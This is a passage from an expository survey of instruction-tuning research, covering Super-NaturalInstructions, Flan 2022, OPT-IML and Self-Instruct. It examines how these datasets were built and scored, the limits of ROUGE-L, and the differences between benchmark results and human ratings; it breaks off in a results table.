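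Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* offers a partial check from outside OpenAI. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. But the report categorizes conversations by subject rather than by what the person wanted done, so a question about a drug's usual dose and a plea for help with a worrying diagnosis would both count as health.

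The consumer figures probably overstate the share of AI use that is hard to score automatically. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and by its own account therefore likely underrepresents business and technical use. Programs can often test code by running it, as HumanEval did with BLOOMZ's code, so some of the missing requests would be easier to score automatically than requests for a letter or a workout plan.

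## Super-NaturalInstructions: a benchmark of 1,616 tasks

OpenAI did not release the prompts and example answers used to train InstructGPT, so other researchers could not study how much of its success came from its data. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Wang and colleagues published Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of 1,616 tasks for training and testing models that follow instructions. They cited the lack of public data as one reason for building it. They used the collection to train Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that outscored the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on the collection's held-out tasks. This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its labelers preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on academic data.

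### Where the tasks came from

The first Natural Instructions had 61 tasks. To enlarge it, the organizers put out an open call on GitHub, and 88 people contributed, including students in a course at Arizona State University. Contributors adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, or invented simple puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One or two other experts reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds. For the English tasks, three crowdworkers also commented on each set of instructions.

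The tasks cover 76 types and 55 languages and include about five million examples. Each task has a definition, a few correct answers and a few wrong ones, most with short explanations. The definitions average 57 words, compared with eight for FLAN's instructions, because contributors were supposed to define each task completely.

Wang and colleagues picked 12 task types by hand for testing. These contain 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages, and the test uses up to 100 examples of each task. They also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test. This separation was stricter than in the first Natural Instructions.

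The answer is normally a label or a single word in six of the 12 types: entailment, telling causes from effects, coreference, dialogue act recognition, judging whether a text answers a question, and word analogies. These six account for 107 of the 154 test tasks. In one dialogue act recognition task, for example, the model reads a description of a chatbot's job and picks one of 47 labels, such as "ORDER_PIZZA". The other six types are rewriting questions, writing titles, turning data into sentences, correcting grammar, tagging keywords, and finding the phrase that several texts share.

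### One task as the model sees it

In one of the word-analogy tasks, the prompt opens with a definition, which explains that each pair links an action to a tool and that the model should replace a question mark with a suitable tool. Two solved examples follow, one of which has the input "eat : fork. cook : ?" and the output "pan". The prompt then gives a new input, "cut : knife. wash : ?", and ends with the word "output" and a colon, after which the model writes its answer.

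The benchmark lists four acceptable answers: soap, washcloth, detergent and rag. "Soap" scores 1 on ROUGE-L. "You could use soap" scores 0.4 because three of its four words are not in the reference. "Sponge" scores 0, although it is also a good answer.

The task's full record also includes a wrong answer, "sink", with the explanation that a sink is not a tool for washing. The standard prompt leaves out wrong answers and explanations because they did not help. In tests on a three-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, adding two wrong answers left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

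### Free text instead of a list of options

The FLAN and T0 papers scored most of their tests by having the model rank the permitted answers. Wang and colleagues rejected this method because it requires knowing each task's options in advance, and they wanted a test that assumed nothing about the particular task. They instead had the model write every answer and scored all the answers with ROUGE-L, which could be used for both entailment labels and newspaper headlines.

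Super-NaturalInstructions uses "open-ended generation" to mean only that the model writes its answer freely. Most of the test tasks have one right answer, unlike a request for a story or advice.

Free text is more demanding than rank classification in one respect, because the model has to write the right label itself and then stop.

On task types that researchers usually score by accuracy, ROUGE-L and accuracy had a correlation of 0.970 across models and task types. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-L works less well for some other tasks. In grammar correction, for example, a model can score highly by copying the faulty sentence, since most of its words also appear in the corrected version.

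### The scores, with and without worked examples

The headline results come from prompts with a definition and two worked examples, so they measure few-shot, not zero-shot, cross-task generalization. Several of the same researchers later ran the English test with definitions alone, and *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports those scores, which are in the last column. All figures are ROUGE-L on the 119 English tasks.

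| Model | Parameters | Definition and two examples | Definition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an example's answer | – | 28.5 | – |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 tuned on the benchmark's training tasks | 175 billion | – | 49.5 |
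| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 | – |

The last row estimates how well a model could do with ordinary supervised training on up to 1,000 labelled examples of each test task. Tk-Instruct closed about 45% of the gap between InstructGPT and that estimate. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 examples per task.

Without worked examples, Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 9.9 points to 5.2. GPT-3's score falls by 38 points, mainly because it generated irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. The only stopping point the researchers set for it was a length limit, and ROUGE-L penalizes every extra word.

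T0 did only slightly better than untuned T5 or a program that copied the answer from a randomly chosen worked example, although T0 had matched or beaten GPT-3 on nine of 11 datasets in its original evaluation. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much from the prompts in T0's training data.

On tasks in the other languages, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and InstructGPT scored 52.8. InstructGPT was hardly better than guessing, since many of these tasks ask whether a sentence describes a cause or an effect, and copying an example's answer scored 50.3.

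The three-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct scored 45.0 when trained and tested with definitions alone, 49.3 with two worked examples and no definition, and 54.3 with both. The examples helped more than the definition, although the benchmark was meant to test whether models can follow instructions. A version trained only on worked examples scored 22.4 when tested with only a definition.

Much of each definition may also have been unnecessary. Yin and colleagues found in 2023 that they could delete 60% of the words in the definitions without lowering a model's score.

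### More tasks, but not more examples of each

Wang and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter version on different numbers of tasks. Its score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks and was still rising at 757. Larger models also did better, but training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. A 770-million-parameter model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a three-billion-parameter model trained on 128 (48.4).

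Training on more than about 64 examples per task did not help. At 64 examples for each of the 757 training tasks, the training set contains only about 48,000 of the millions of examples in the collection.

A later experiment supports the idea that variety matters more than quantity. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to replace one string of letters with another, treating each replacement rule as an instruction. They kept the training set at a million examples and changed only the number of rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with few examples of each rule. Replacing letters is much simpler than following a written request, so the exact threshold probably does not carry over to language tasks.

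The benchmark results were encouraging for academic groups. One training run of the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct took four hours on Google's AI chips, and contributors could write new tasks without special hardware. But the finding is about scores on short benchmark answers, and it does not show that a model would learn more about writing letters from a 758th research task than from 100 real requests for letters.

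### What the 0.998 correlation measured

To check whether ROUGE-L matched human judgment, Wang and colleagues drew 60 of the English test tasks at random and ten items from each. For every item, one crowdworker compared a model's answer with the reference answer and either chose the better one or called a tie. Workers preferred Tk-Instruct's answer or called a tie on 77% of the items. Across the handful of systems in the study, this percentage had a correlation of 0.998 with the ROUGE-L score.

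This is good evidence that ROUGE-L ranked these systems correctly on these tasks. But each system contributes only one pair of averages, so errors on individual answers can cancel out. The systems were also far apart in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Only one worker judged each item, so the study has no measure of agreement between workers.

The two measures also depend on the same reference answers. If the reference is "cause" and the model writes "cause", its ROUGE-L score is perfect, and the worker, who sees two identical answers, should call a tie. If the model writes "effect", its score is zero and the worker should prefer the reference. For tasks with labels as answers, the human evaluation is therefore close to a second check for a match, unlike a comparison of two replies to a request for career advice, where the judge has no answer key.

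*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) tested ROUGE-L on individual answers to 20 of the benchmark's English test tasks. Three people rated the correctness of each answer. ROUGE-L put pairs of answers in the same order as the human ratings, counting ties, 90% of the time on tasks with short answers but only 48% of the time on tasks with long ones. GPT-4 reached only 58% on the long answers, even when it was given the references.

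Doostmohammadi and colleagues explain that a task such as writing a title has many good answers, but the benchmark usually supplies only one or a few. They also found problems with short answers. In one entailment task, the labels include "B entails A" and "B contradicts A", so a wrong label can score 0.66 because two of its three words match. They warn that averaging over many tasks hides such differences between them.

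Even a correct one-word answer can score zero on ROUGE-L if the reference is a different word. *Instructive Decoding* (2023) describes a method that lowered a model's score on the word analogy tasks, although some of the new answers followed the instructions better. In one case the model answered "spatula" and the reference was "knife", though both were reasonable.

ROUGE-L can still be useful for comparing whole systems on more open-ended requests. *SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared it with human ratings of 12 models on 252 everyday requests, which several of the Super-NaturalInstructions researchers wrote later in 2022. The models' average ROUGE-L scores and average human ratings had a correlation of 0.933. However, GPT-4 ranked third by ROUGE-L and first by human ratings, and one answer with the highest human rating had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.143.

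The same comparison shows that the ranking of models can change with the choice of requests, even when the measure stays the same. On the 252 requests, both people and ROUGE-L ranked InstructGPT above a GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. On the benchmark's own tasks, with definitions alone, the tuned GPT-3 had scored higher on ROUGE-L, by 49.5 to 40.8. So even if ROUGE-L had matched human judgement perfectly on the benchmark, it would not have shown which model was better for everyday use.

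Other researchers nevertheless relied on the correlation. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (Isonuma, Mori and Sakata, 2023) used the same 119 tasks and cited the human evaluation in choosing ROUGE-L for all of them. *REFINE-AF* (2025) also used these tasks, with definitions alone, and reported only ROUGE-L because an earlier study had done so.

### Why a smaller model beat InstructGPT

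The InstructGPT model in this test may not have been the version that OpenAI's labelers liked best. Wang and colleagues describe it as trained with reinforcement learning, but they used text-davinci-001. Wang, Kordi and colleagues describe that model as the InstructGPT version closest to supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and say that newer versions used methods such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI might also have trained the model on some of the benchmark's tasks, which would have helped it, but outsiders could not check.

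Tk-Instruct probably beat InstructGPT mainly because it had trained on 757 tasks written in the same format as the test tasks. A GPT-3 model tuned on the same tasks also beat InstructGPT, so the advantage did not depend on Tk-Instruct's smaller size or different architecture. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute the advantage to "similar instruction style and formatting".

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, tested how much format matters. They trained a T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions and gave it similar held-out tasks from FLAN, CrossFit and two other collections. The model averaged 10.8 on ROUGE-L with the prompts in their original formats, and 46.6 after a GPT-3.5 model rewrote them in the Super-NaturalInstructions format. Part of this gain may come from the worked examples in the new format, which the original prompts often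 lacked. Still, a model that could follow any clear instruction should not have done so badly on the originals.

The answer format also affected scores. A lightly trained 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct beat T0 on classification by 44% to 34% when Kung and Peng let the models write freely, but T0 led by 51% to 47% when both had to choose from the list of permitted labels. T0 was a much larger model, so its lead does not show that its training data was better. Tk-Instruct kept a wide lead on tasks that required writing, scoring 42 to T0's 27 on ROUGE-L, so the list of labels explains only part of the difference.

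Another of their comparisons suggests that training on the benchmark improves classification more than writing. Alpaca, a version of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on machine-written instructions, got 45% of the classification answers right and scored 44 on the writing tasks. LLaMA tuned on the benchmark's training tasks got 59% and 49. The gain was 14 points for classification but only about four for writing.

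Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT was larger when the prompt included two worked examples than when it had none, even though the examples should have shown InstructGPT what kind of answer the test required. Tk-Instruct had trained on prompts with two examples in the same places, which may have taught it to make better use of them. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of scores come from separate experiments.

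Short reference answers may have helped Tk-Instruct too. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found in *How Far Can Camels Go?* that answers in the Super-NaturalInstructions training data averaged 39 tokens, compared with 358 in ShareGPT, a collection of AI chatbot conversations shared by users. It is unclear how often InstructGPT lost points on ROUGE-L by giving longer answers. Many of the example answers in its training were short, and the worked examples should have discouraged it from adding explanations.

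Tk-Instruct was therefore better at reading a research task in a familiar format and giving the brief answer that the task's creators expected. This ability extended to types of task that were missing from the training data. OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to requests for writing and ideas, so their preference for InstructGPT does not contradict the benchmark result.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's answers are "generally still skewed to short responses". They suggest that this may reflect the tasks available in the field, and warn that it makes general-purpose models harder to build. A shortage of suitable datasets plausibly explains the skew in the collection as a whole, but it does not fully explain the skew in the test. The collection also contains summarization and dialogue generation, and neither was among the 12 task types that Wang and colleagues chose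 for testing in 2022. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) used both in a test of 15 of the collection's tasks.

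## Flan 2022 and OPT-IML: more tasks, same measure

By the end of 2022, Google and Meta had each trained models on almost 2,000 public language tasks, about 30 times as many as Wei and colleagues had counted for FLAN. Both companies published this work after the InstructGPT paper but still relied mainly on benchmark scores to evaluate their models. Google's researchers introduced the Flan 2022 collection in October 2022, along with Flan-T5 and the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. Longpre and colleagues then examined the parts of the training recipe separately in *The Flan Collection*. For *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) at Meta tuned models with up to 175 billion parameters on a similar collection.

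### Merging the earlier collections

Longpre and colleagues list 14 public instruction-tuning collections from May 2020 to December 2022. The early ones mostly turned existing datasets into instructions. Later ones merged the early ones and added languages or new kinds of training examples. The table shows seven of the 14.

| Released | Collection | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | 61 | 620,000 |
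| September 2021 | FLAN | 62 | 4.4 million |
| October 2021 | P3, used for T0 | 62 | 12 million |
| April 2022 | Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | 5 million |
| October 2022 | Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million |
| November 2022 | xP3, used for BLOOMZ | 71 | 81 million |
| December 2022 | OPT-IML | 2,207 | 18 million |

The counts are rough because each project defined a task differently. Iyer and colleagues, for example, put their total at 1,991.

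Flan 2022 combines FLAN's datasets, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with new data for dialogue, programming and reasoning. OPT-IML draws on eight collections, including those three. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 contains about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks, and that OPT-IML contains nearly all of Flan 2022's. Two large companies had collected public data and ended up with almost the same tasks, which suggests that not much more was available in this form. Longpre and colleagues expected future growth to come partly from machine-written instructions, especially for creative requests and open-ended dialogue.

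### Four changes to the training mix

Flan 2022 also differed from the earlier collections in how its creators prepared the examples. Longpre and colleagues tested four techniques:

- **Mixed prompts.** Some training prompts contain only an instruction, and others add worked examples.
- **Chain-of-thought data.** Some training answers write out the reasoning before giving the result.
- **Reversed tasks.** As in FLAN and P3, some prompts swap question and answer. For a programming exercise, the model reads the code and writes the problem that the code solves.
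- **Balanced sources.** The researchers set the share of training examples from each source, so that a collection with many tasks does not crowd out the others.

They then retrained a three-billion-parameter T5, leaving out one technique at a time. They started from the same next-word-prediction version of T5 that Sanh and colleagues had used for T0, and also tuned this model on three of the older collections. The "trained tasks" in the table are eight question-answering and entailment datasets that Flan 2022 includes. MMLU is the set of exam questions that Anthropic also used, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM had scored below the average human rater.

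| Training data | Trained tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
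| FLAN (2021) | 68.4 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| P3, all datasets | 70.5 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Flan 2022 beat the best of the older collections by 4.2 points on zero-shot MMLU and by 17.6 points when the prompt included worked examples. The few-shot gap is larger partly because FLAN and P3 had trained models mostly for zero-shot prompts. Google's announcement of the collection, by Longpre and colleagues, reports better results than comparable collections on every benchmark tested, but its table shows the model tuned on the 2021 FLAN data scoring 1.9 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard without worked examples. Flan 2022 scored higher on the same problems when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (33.9 against 26.0).

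Longpre and colleagues found that replacing as little as 5% of the zero-shot training prompts with few-shot ones clearly improved both zero-shot and few-shot results. They had expected a trade-off between the two. OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on both kinds of prompt, but did not test the effect of mixing them.

Iyer and colleagues tried something similar at Meta and got worse results. When only about 7.5% of their training prompts contained worked examples, the model's score on word analogies with five examples in the prompt fell from 55.9 to 36.5. The model might have overfitted to the three line breaks between examples, since changing this separator at test time removed much of the problem. Google's prompts varied the separators, the spacing and the position of the instruction. Formatting may therefore explain most of the difference between the two studies' results on worked examples.

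Removing the reversed tasks did not affect performance on the tasks in the training set, but it lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points. The older collections already contained some reversed tasks, so this experiment seems to have removed only the ones Google added to the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. It is not obvious why training a model to write a programming exercise from its solution would help it answer exam questions.

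Iyer and colleagues, by contrast, deleted the reversed prompts from FLAN and P3. Reversing the prompts turns a question-answering dataset into a question-writing one, which made it hard to say which category the dataset belonged to and therefore what the test held out. This was a sound reason, but the deletion removed some of the few prompts in these collections with many acceptable answers. Google's results suggest that it may also have lowered OPT-IML's scores.

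### A new meaning of "held out"

Longpre and colleagues call MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard their "Held-Out" tasks because Flan 2022 does not include them. Google's researchers removed the MMLU questions in Super-NaturalInstructions before training. But they kept other question-answering tasks, including two sets of multiple-choice science questions called ARC and a set of middle-school science exams. MMLU also consists of multiple-choice questions, many of them about science, so the model was trained on questions similar to those in the test.

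Under their 2021 rule, Wei and colleagues would have removed every question-answering dataset from training before a test like this, and no single FLAN model was trained on all the data. Google's later scheme tests the model that people can download and compares training recipes fairly, but it gives weaker evidence that a model can do a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

Iyer and colleagues separated the two questions by testing at three levels:

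1. tasks from categories that are missing from the training data, such as word analogies and grammar correction
2. new datasets from categories that the model has trained on
3. new examples from datasets that the model has trained on

OPT-IML placed MMLU at the second of its three levels. Only the first level corresponds to FLAN's test, and the third is ordinary supervised learning. OPT-IML looked for leaks by searching for 13-word sequences shared by training and test tasks, then checking about 14,000 suspicious task pairs by hand.

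Later research suggests how much practice on similar questions can matter. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned language models from before November 2023 on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the models' MMLU accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on average. Before this fine-tuning, newer models had led older ones by about seven points at the same pretraining compute. The lead vanished once all of the models had trained on the same questions.

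Leaked test questions probably do not explain the newer models' advantage. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models did no better than older ones when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities of possible answers. The newer models clearly led only when the same questions came with a list of options. The researchers do not regard training on the kind of task being tested as cheating. They recommend giving all models the same training before comparing them.

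Longpre and colleagues started every model in their comparison from the same T5, so differences in pretraining cannot explain Flan 2022's lead. But the collections may have included different amounts of multiple-choice practice, which could explain some of the 4.2-point gain on MMLU. P3 also contained plenty of multiple-choice questions, though.

### What more tasks added

To see how the number of tasks mattered, Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of between eight tasks and the whole collection. Every selection included the eight trained tasks from the table above. Scores on these peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. MMLU scores kept rising in all but the smallest model, roughly according to

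score ≈ a + b × log(number of tasks)

where a and b depend on the model. On such a curve, every doubling of the number of tasks adds the same number of points. Going from eight tasks to 1,836 takes almost eight doublings. One more would require another 1,836 tasks, and Google and Meta had already gathered most of the public ones.

Meta's results were similar. Iyer and colleagues tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, and its scores improved on new categories and new datasets but stayed about the same on datasets it had trained on. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned BLOOMZ and the multilingual mT0, and found that mT0 beat the similar-sized T0 even on English tasks, although only 39% of its tuning data was in English. They attributed this to the tasks and prompts they had added to P3.

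These curves are a good reason to collect more tasks if the goal is high scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. Someone who needs a model for a few known jobs has less reason to go beyond a couple of hundred tasks.

However, the number of tasks in a source is a poor guide to the source's value. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 85% of the tasks in Flan 2022. When Longpre and colleagues mixed all their sources equally and then left out one at a time, removing Super-NaturalInstructions lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points, from 47.3. Removing FLAN's few dozen datasets lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing the parts of P3 that FLAN did not already cover lowered it by 2.6. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting further gains from more tasks unless the tasks are also varied and well made.

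The dialogue data contributed least, at 0.2 points, but this is little evidence of its value in conversation because MMLU contains no dialogue. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless used the ranking, along with their own judgement, to decide how much of each source to include. MMLU therefore influenced the makeup of the training data, although its questions were not in it.

### OPT-IML's results

Iyer and colleagues started from OPT, Meta's openly released counterpart to GPT-3. Like Sanh and colleagues, they ranked the permitted answers when a task had a fixed list. For other tasks, they had the model write its answer and scored it by ROUGE-L or exact match. The table compares the 175-billion-parameter OPT, its instruction-tuned version, and an earlier instruction-tuned model. The scores are averages. They are zero-shot except on BIG-Bench Hard, where the prompts included three worked examples.

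| Test | OPT | OPT-IML | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of FLAN's datasets | 40.6 | 65.7 | 62.3 (FLAN, 137 billion) |
| T0's held-out datasets and a few others | 46.5 | 53.2 | 53.8 (T0, 11 billion) |
| Three task types from Super-NaturalInstructions | 33.3 | 51.5 | 46.1 (Tk-Instruct, 11 billion) |
| MMLU | 27.3 | 49.1 | 53.7 (Flan-T5, 11 billion) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 30.2 | 35.7 | 45.3 (Flan-T5, 11 billion) |

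For the last two rows, Iyer and colleagues trained a version of OPT-IML on all 1,991 tasks. The comparison with FLAN gives OPT-IML a slight advantage, because OPT-IML had trained on other question-answering datasets and FLAN had not. Tk-Instruct overtook OPT-IML, 65.3 to 53.6, when the prompts contained two worked examples, as they had in Tk-Instruct's training.

On a separate set of 14 standard benchmarks, tuning raised the largest model's zero-shot average from 61.4 to 68.2. But the untuned OPT scored 69.9 with 32 worked examples in its prompt, and tuning raised that score by less than half a point. As with FLAN on translation, much of the benefit was that users no longer had to supply examples.

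Flan-T5 did better than OPT-IML on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard with a sixteenth of the parameters. The two task collections were nearly the same, so the choice of tasks cannot explain much of the gap. Iyer and colleagues point out that T5 had trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on only 180 billion, and that their architectures also differed. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompt formatting played a large part, but no one ran the experiment that would separate these causes.

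### Dialogue data that lowered the scores

Iyer and colleagues also tried to make OPT-IML more conversational. They took 320,543 dialogues from the training data for BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, and made them 0.5% of the training mix. The average zero-shot score on their development tasks fell from 46.0 to 44.8, while the five-shot average hardly changed. The largest zero-shot losses were in stereotype detection (58.9 to 51.9) and word analogies (17.2 to 10.4).

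When they read the answers, they found that the model had become worse at producing the required format, often a single word or a pair of phrases copied from the input. They note that its lower score on stereotypes did not mean it had become more biased. They left the dialogue data out of the final models.

This is the clearest case in these two studies of researchers deciding against conversation because of benchmark scores. One aim of adding dialogue data was to make the model better to talk to, but Iyer and colleagues did not report whether people found it so. They measured its conversation only by ROUGE-L on a few dialogue datasets, where its zero-shot score stayed at 16.1.

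Their decision was still reasonable given their goal. A model that cannot give a one-word answer when told to is worse at following instructions, and a user might well notice. The dialogues also came as whole conversations without any instruction, so the experiment does not show that training on requests to an assistant would have had the same effect.

The published evaluation of OPT-IML includes no human ratings and no requests from users. Meta could probably have afforded to collect both. It tuned the largest model on 128 high-end processors for three days, and it had paid people to judge its chatbots since at least 2020. Meta also had researchers who knew how to test conversation, including Kurt Shuster, who led the BlenderBot 3 paper and worked on OPT-IML. But on this project, the researchers were studying how choices about training data affect generalization to other tasks.

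### Why Google left out human feedback

Longpre and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant, and give two reasons for studying instruction tuning without human feedback. First, little human-feedback data was public, and what existed might suit only the model it came from. Second, they wanted other researchers to be able to repeat and extend the work, so they released their data and templates.

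Their other reason was that instruction tuning alone raised benchmark scores and already showed "great promise in enhancing human preferred responses on open-ended tasks". They cited the original Flan 2022 study for the effect on preferences and ran no preference test of their own. They wrote that it was still an open question how far one could get without paying for human answers or ratings, and that answering it might narrow the gap between public and private research.

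This makes it unlikely that Google's researchers had simply overlooked open-ended requests. Quoc Le, one of the *Flan Collection* researchers, had also worked on LaMDA, which Google tested almost entirely with human raters. The group knew about this alternative, had some evidence that its method also helped with open-ended requests, and chose a question that outsiders could study too.

Their claim that human feedback improved open-ended answers at the expense of traditional language tasks was weaker than the rest of their case against it. They cited Anthropic's work as one example, although the zero-shot scores of Anthropic's largest models had mostly risen.

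Longpre and colleagues also had in mind companies rather than people chatting with an assistant. Companies often fine-tune a model for one job, such as sorting medical questions, and Flan-T5 was a better starting point for this than plain T5. It learned five new tasks faster and usually reached higher scores. On some tasks with few training examples, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a fine-tuned T5. Benchmark scores are a sensible measure for that kind of use.

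Yi Tay, who worked on both Flan papers, described the approach's limits in the post *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* (Tay, 2023), calling it instruction tuning on "academic tasks for academic tasks", with typically short outputs. He added that the original study had still found Flan more usable for open-ended requests, including creative writing and explanations.

### Choosing a good answer and writing one

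*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, June 2023), an outside evaluation, shows how far the benefit extended. It compared open models on problem-solving benchmarks and on 200 prompts for writing such as advice, memos, arguments and poems. ChatGPT graded each piece of writing from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence.

The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averaged 50.8 on five problem-solving benchmarks, ahead of a 30-billion-parameter version of Alpaca (48.6), even though it solved none of the programming problems. In the writing test it came last of five models, scoring 2.58 for relevance and 3.15 for coherence. Flan-Alpaca, a T5-based model of the same size tuned on machine-written instructions, scored 3.51 and 3.46 in the writing test but only 45.3 in problem-solving. Chia and colleagues suggest that the machine-written instructions prepared Flan-Alpaca better for real writing prompts because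 they were more varied.

For one prompt, Flan-T5 had to give arguments for and against the view that ethical concerns should not constrain scientific research. Its whole answer was two sentences about the state's duty to protect the public and the immorality of experiments on people who cannot refuse consent. ChatGPT rated the answer 2 for relevance.

ChatGPT was an imperfect judge because it also graded its own answers, giving them the highest average score, and its instructions reserved top relevance marks for thorough answers, so a short one could hardly score well. But even with a better judge, two sentences would be a poor response to a request for a debate.

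Chia and colleagues also used Askell and colleagues' test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, in which a model picks the better of two replies. Flan-T5 averaged 76.7%, against 52.5% for the untuned T5 and 65.9% for Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Flan-T5 was good at picking the helpful one of two replies, but its own answers to open-ended requests were often too thin to be helpful.

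## Self-Instruct: a second test built from everyday requests

In December 2022, eight months after the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark, six of its authors and a new colleague published Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes its own training data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues tested the result on the benchmark's 119 English tasks and on 252 new requests of the kind people might send to an assistant. The models ranked differently on the two tests.

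The researchers wanted a new source of data because writing instructions by hand was expensive and the people who did it mostly wrote popular language-processing tasks. The resulting collections missed many things a user could ask for and many ways of asking.

### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example. They aimed for varied and interesting uses and did not consult existing datasets. A program then generated more in four steps:

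1. It showed GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions, normally six written by people and two by GPT-3, and had GPT-3 continue the list.
2. It asked GPT-3 whether each new instruction was a classification task.
3. It had GPT-3 write an input, if the instruction needed one, and an answer. For classification, GPT-3 wrote the label first, because otherwise the inputs tended to favour one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
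4. It removed duplicates and obvious failures. A new instruction stayed only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every earlier one was below 0.7.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600. Only 22% of the instructions were for classification. One researcher checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. In one bad example, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data anyway, for another $338.

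### The same models on two tests

Wang, Kordi and colleagues added a second test because their own benchmark covered existing research tasks thoroughly, but most of those were "proposed for research purposes and skewed toward classification". To measure practical value, they listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 instructions with a reference answer for each. The instructions include requests for tips on staying calm during a class presentation, the pros and cons of a remote-working policy, and a plan for a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles.

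No automatic score suited many of these requests, and some, such as translating a logical formula into English, were too hard for ordinary crowdworkers to judge. Two of the researchers who had written the instructions therefore rated the answers themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. They used four grades:

- A: valid and satisfying
- B: acceptable, with minor errors
- C: relevant, but with significant errors
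- D: irrelevant or invalid

The model trained on its own data earned an A for five short tips on presentations. It got a C for a blog-post outline that consisted of "Introduction", "List of Gift Ideas" and "Conclusion". When asked to rewrite "David wears a hat everyday" with alliteration, it returned the sentence almost unchanged and got a D; the reference answer was "David dons a derby daily". Yet the D-grade answer would score 0.36 on ROUGE-L, while the A-grade tips would score less than 0.2 because they share few words with their reference.

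To compare the training data fairly, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from T0's collection and the same number from Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), reports how many answers received each grade. The table lists these counts beside the benchmark scores, which are for prompts with a definition and no worked examples. All the models are versions of GPT-3.

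| Model | Benchmark (ROUGE-L) | A grades, out of 252 | A or B grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| Tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
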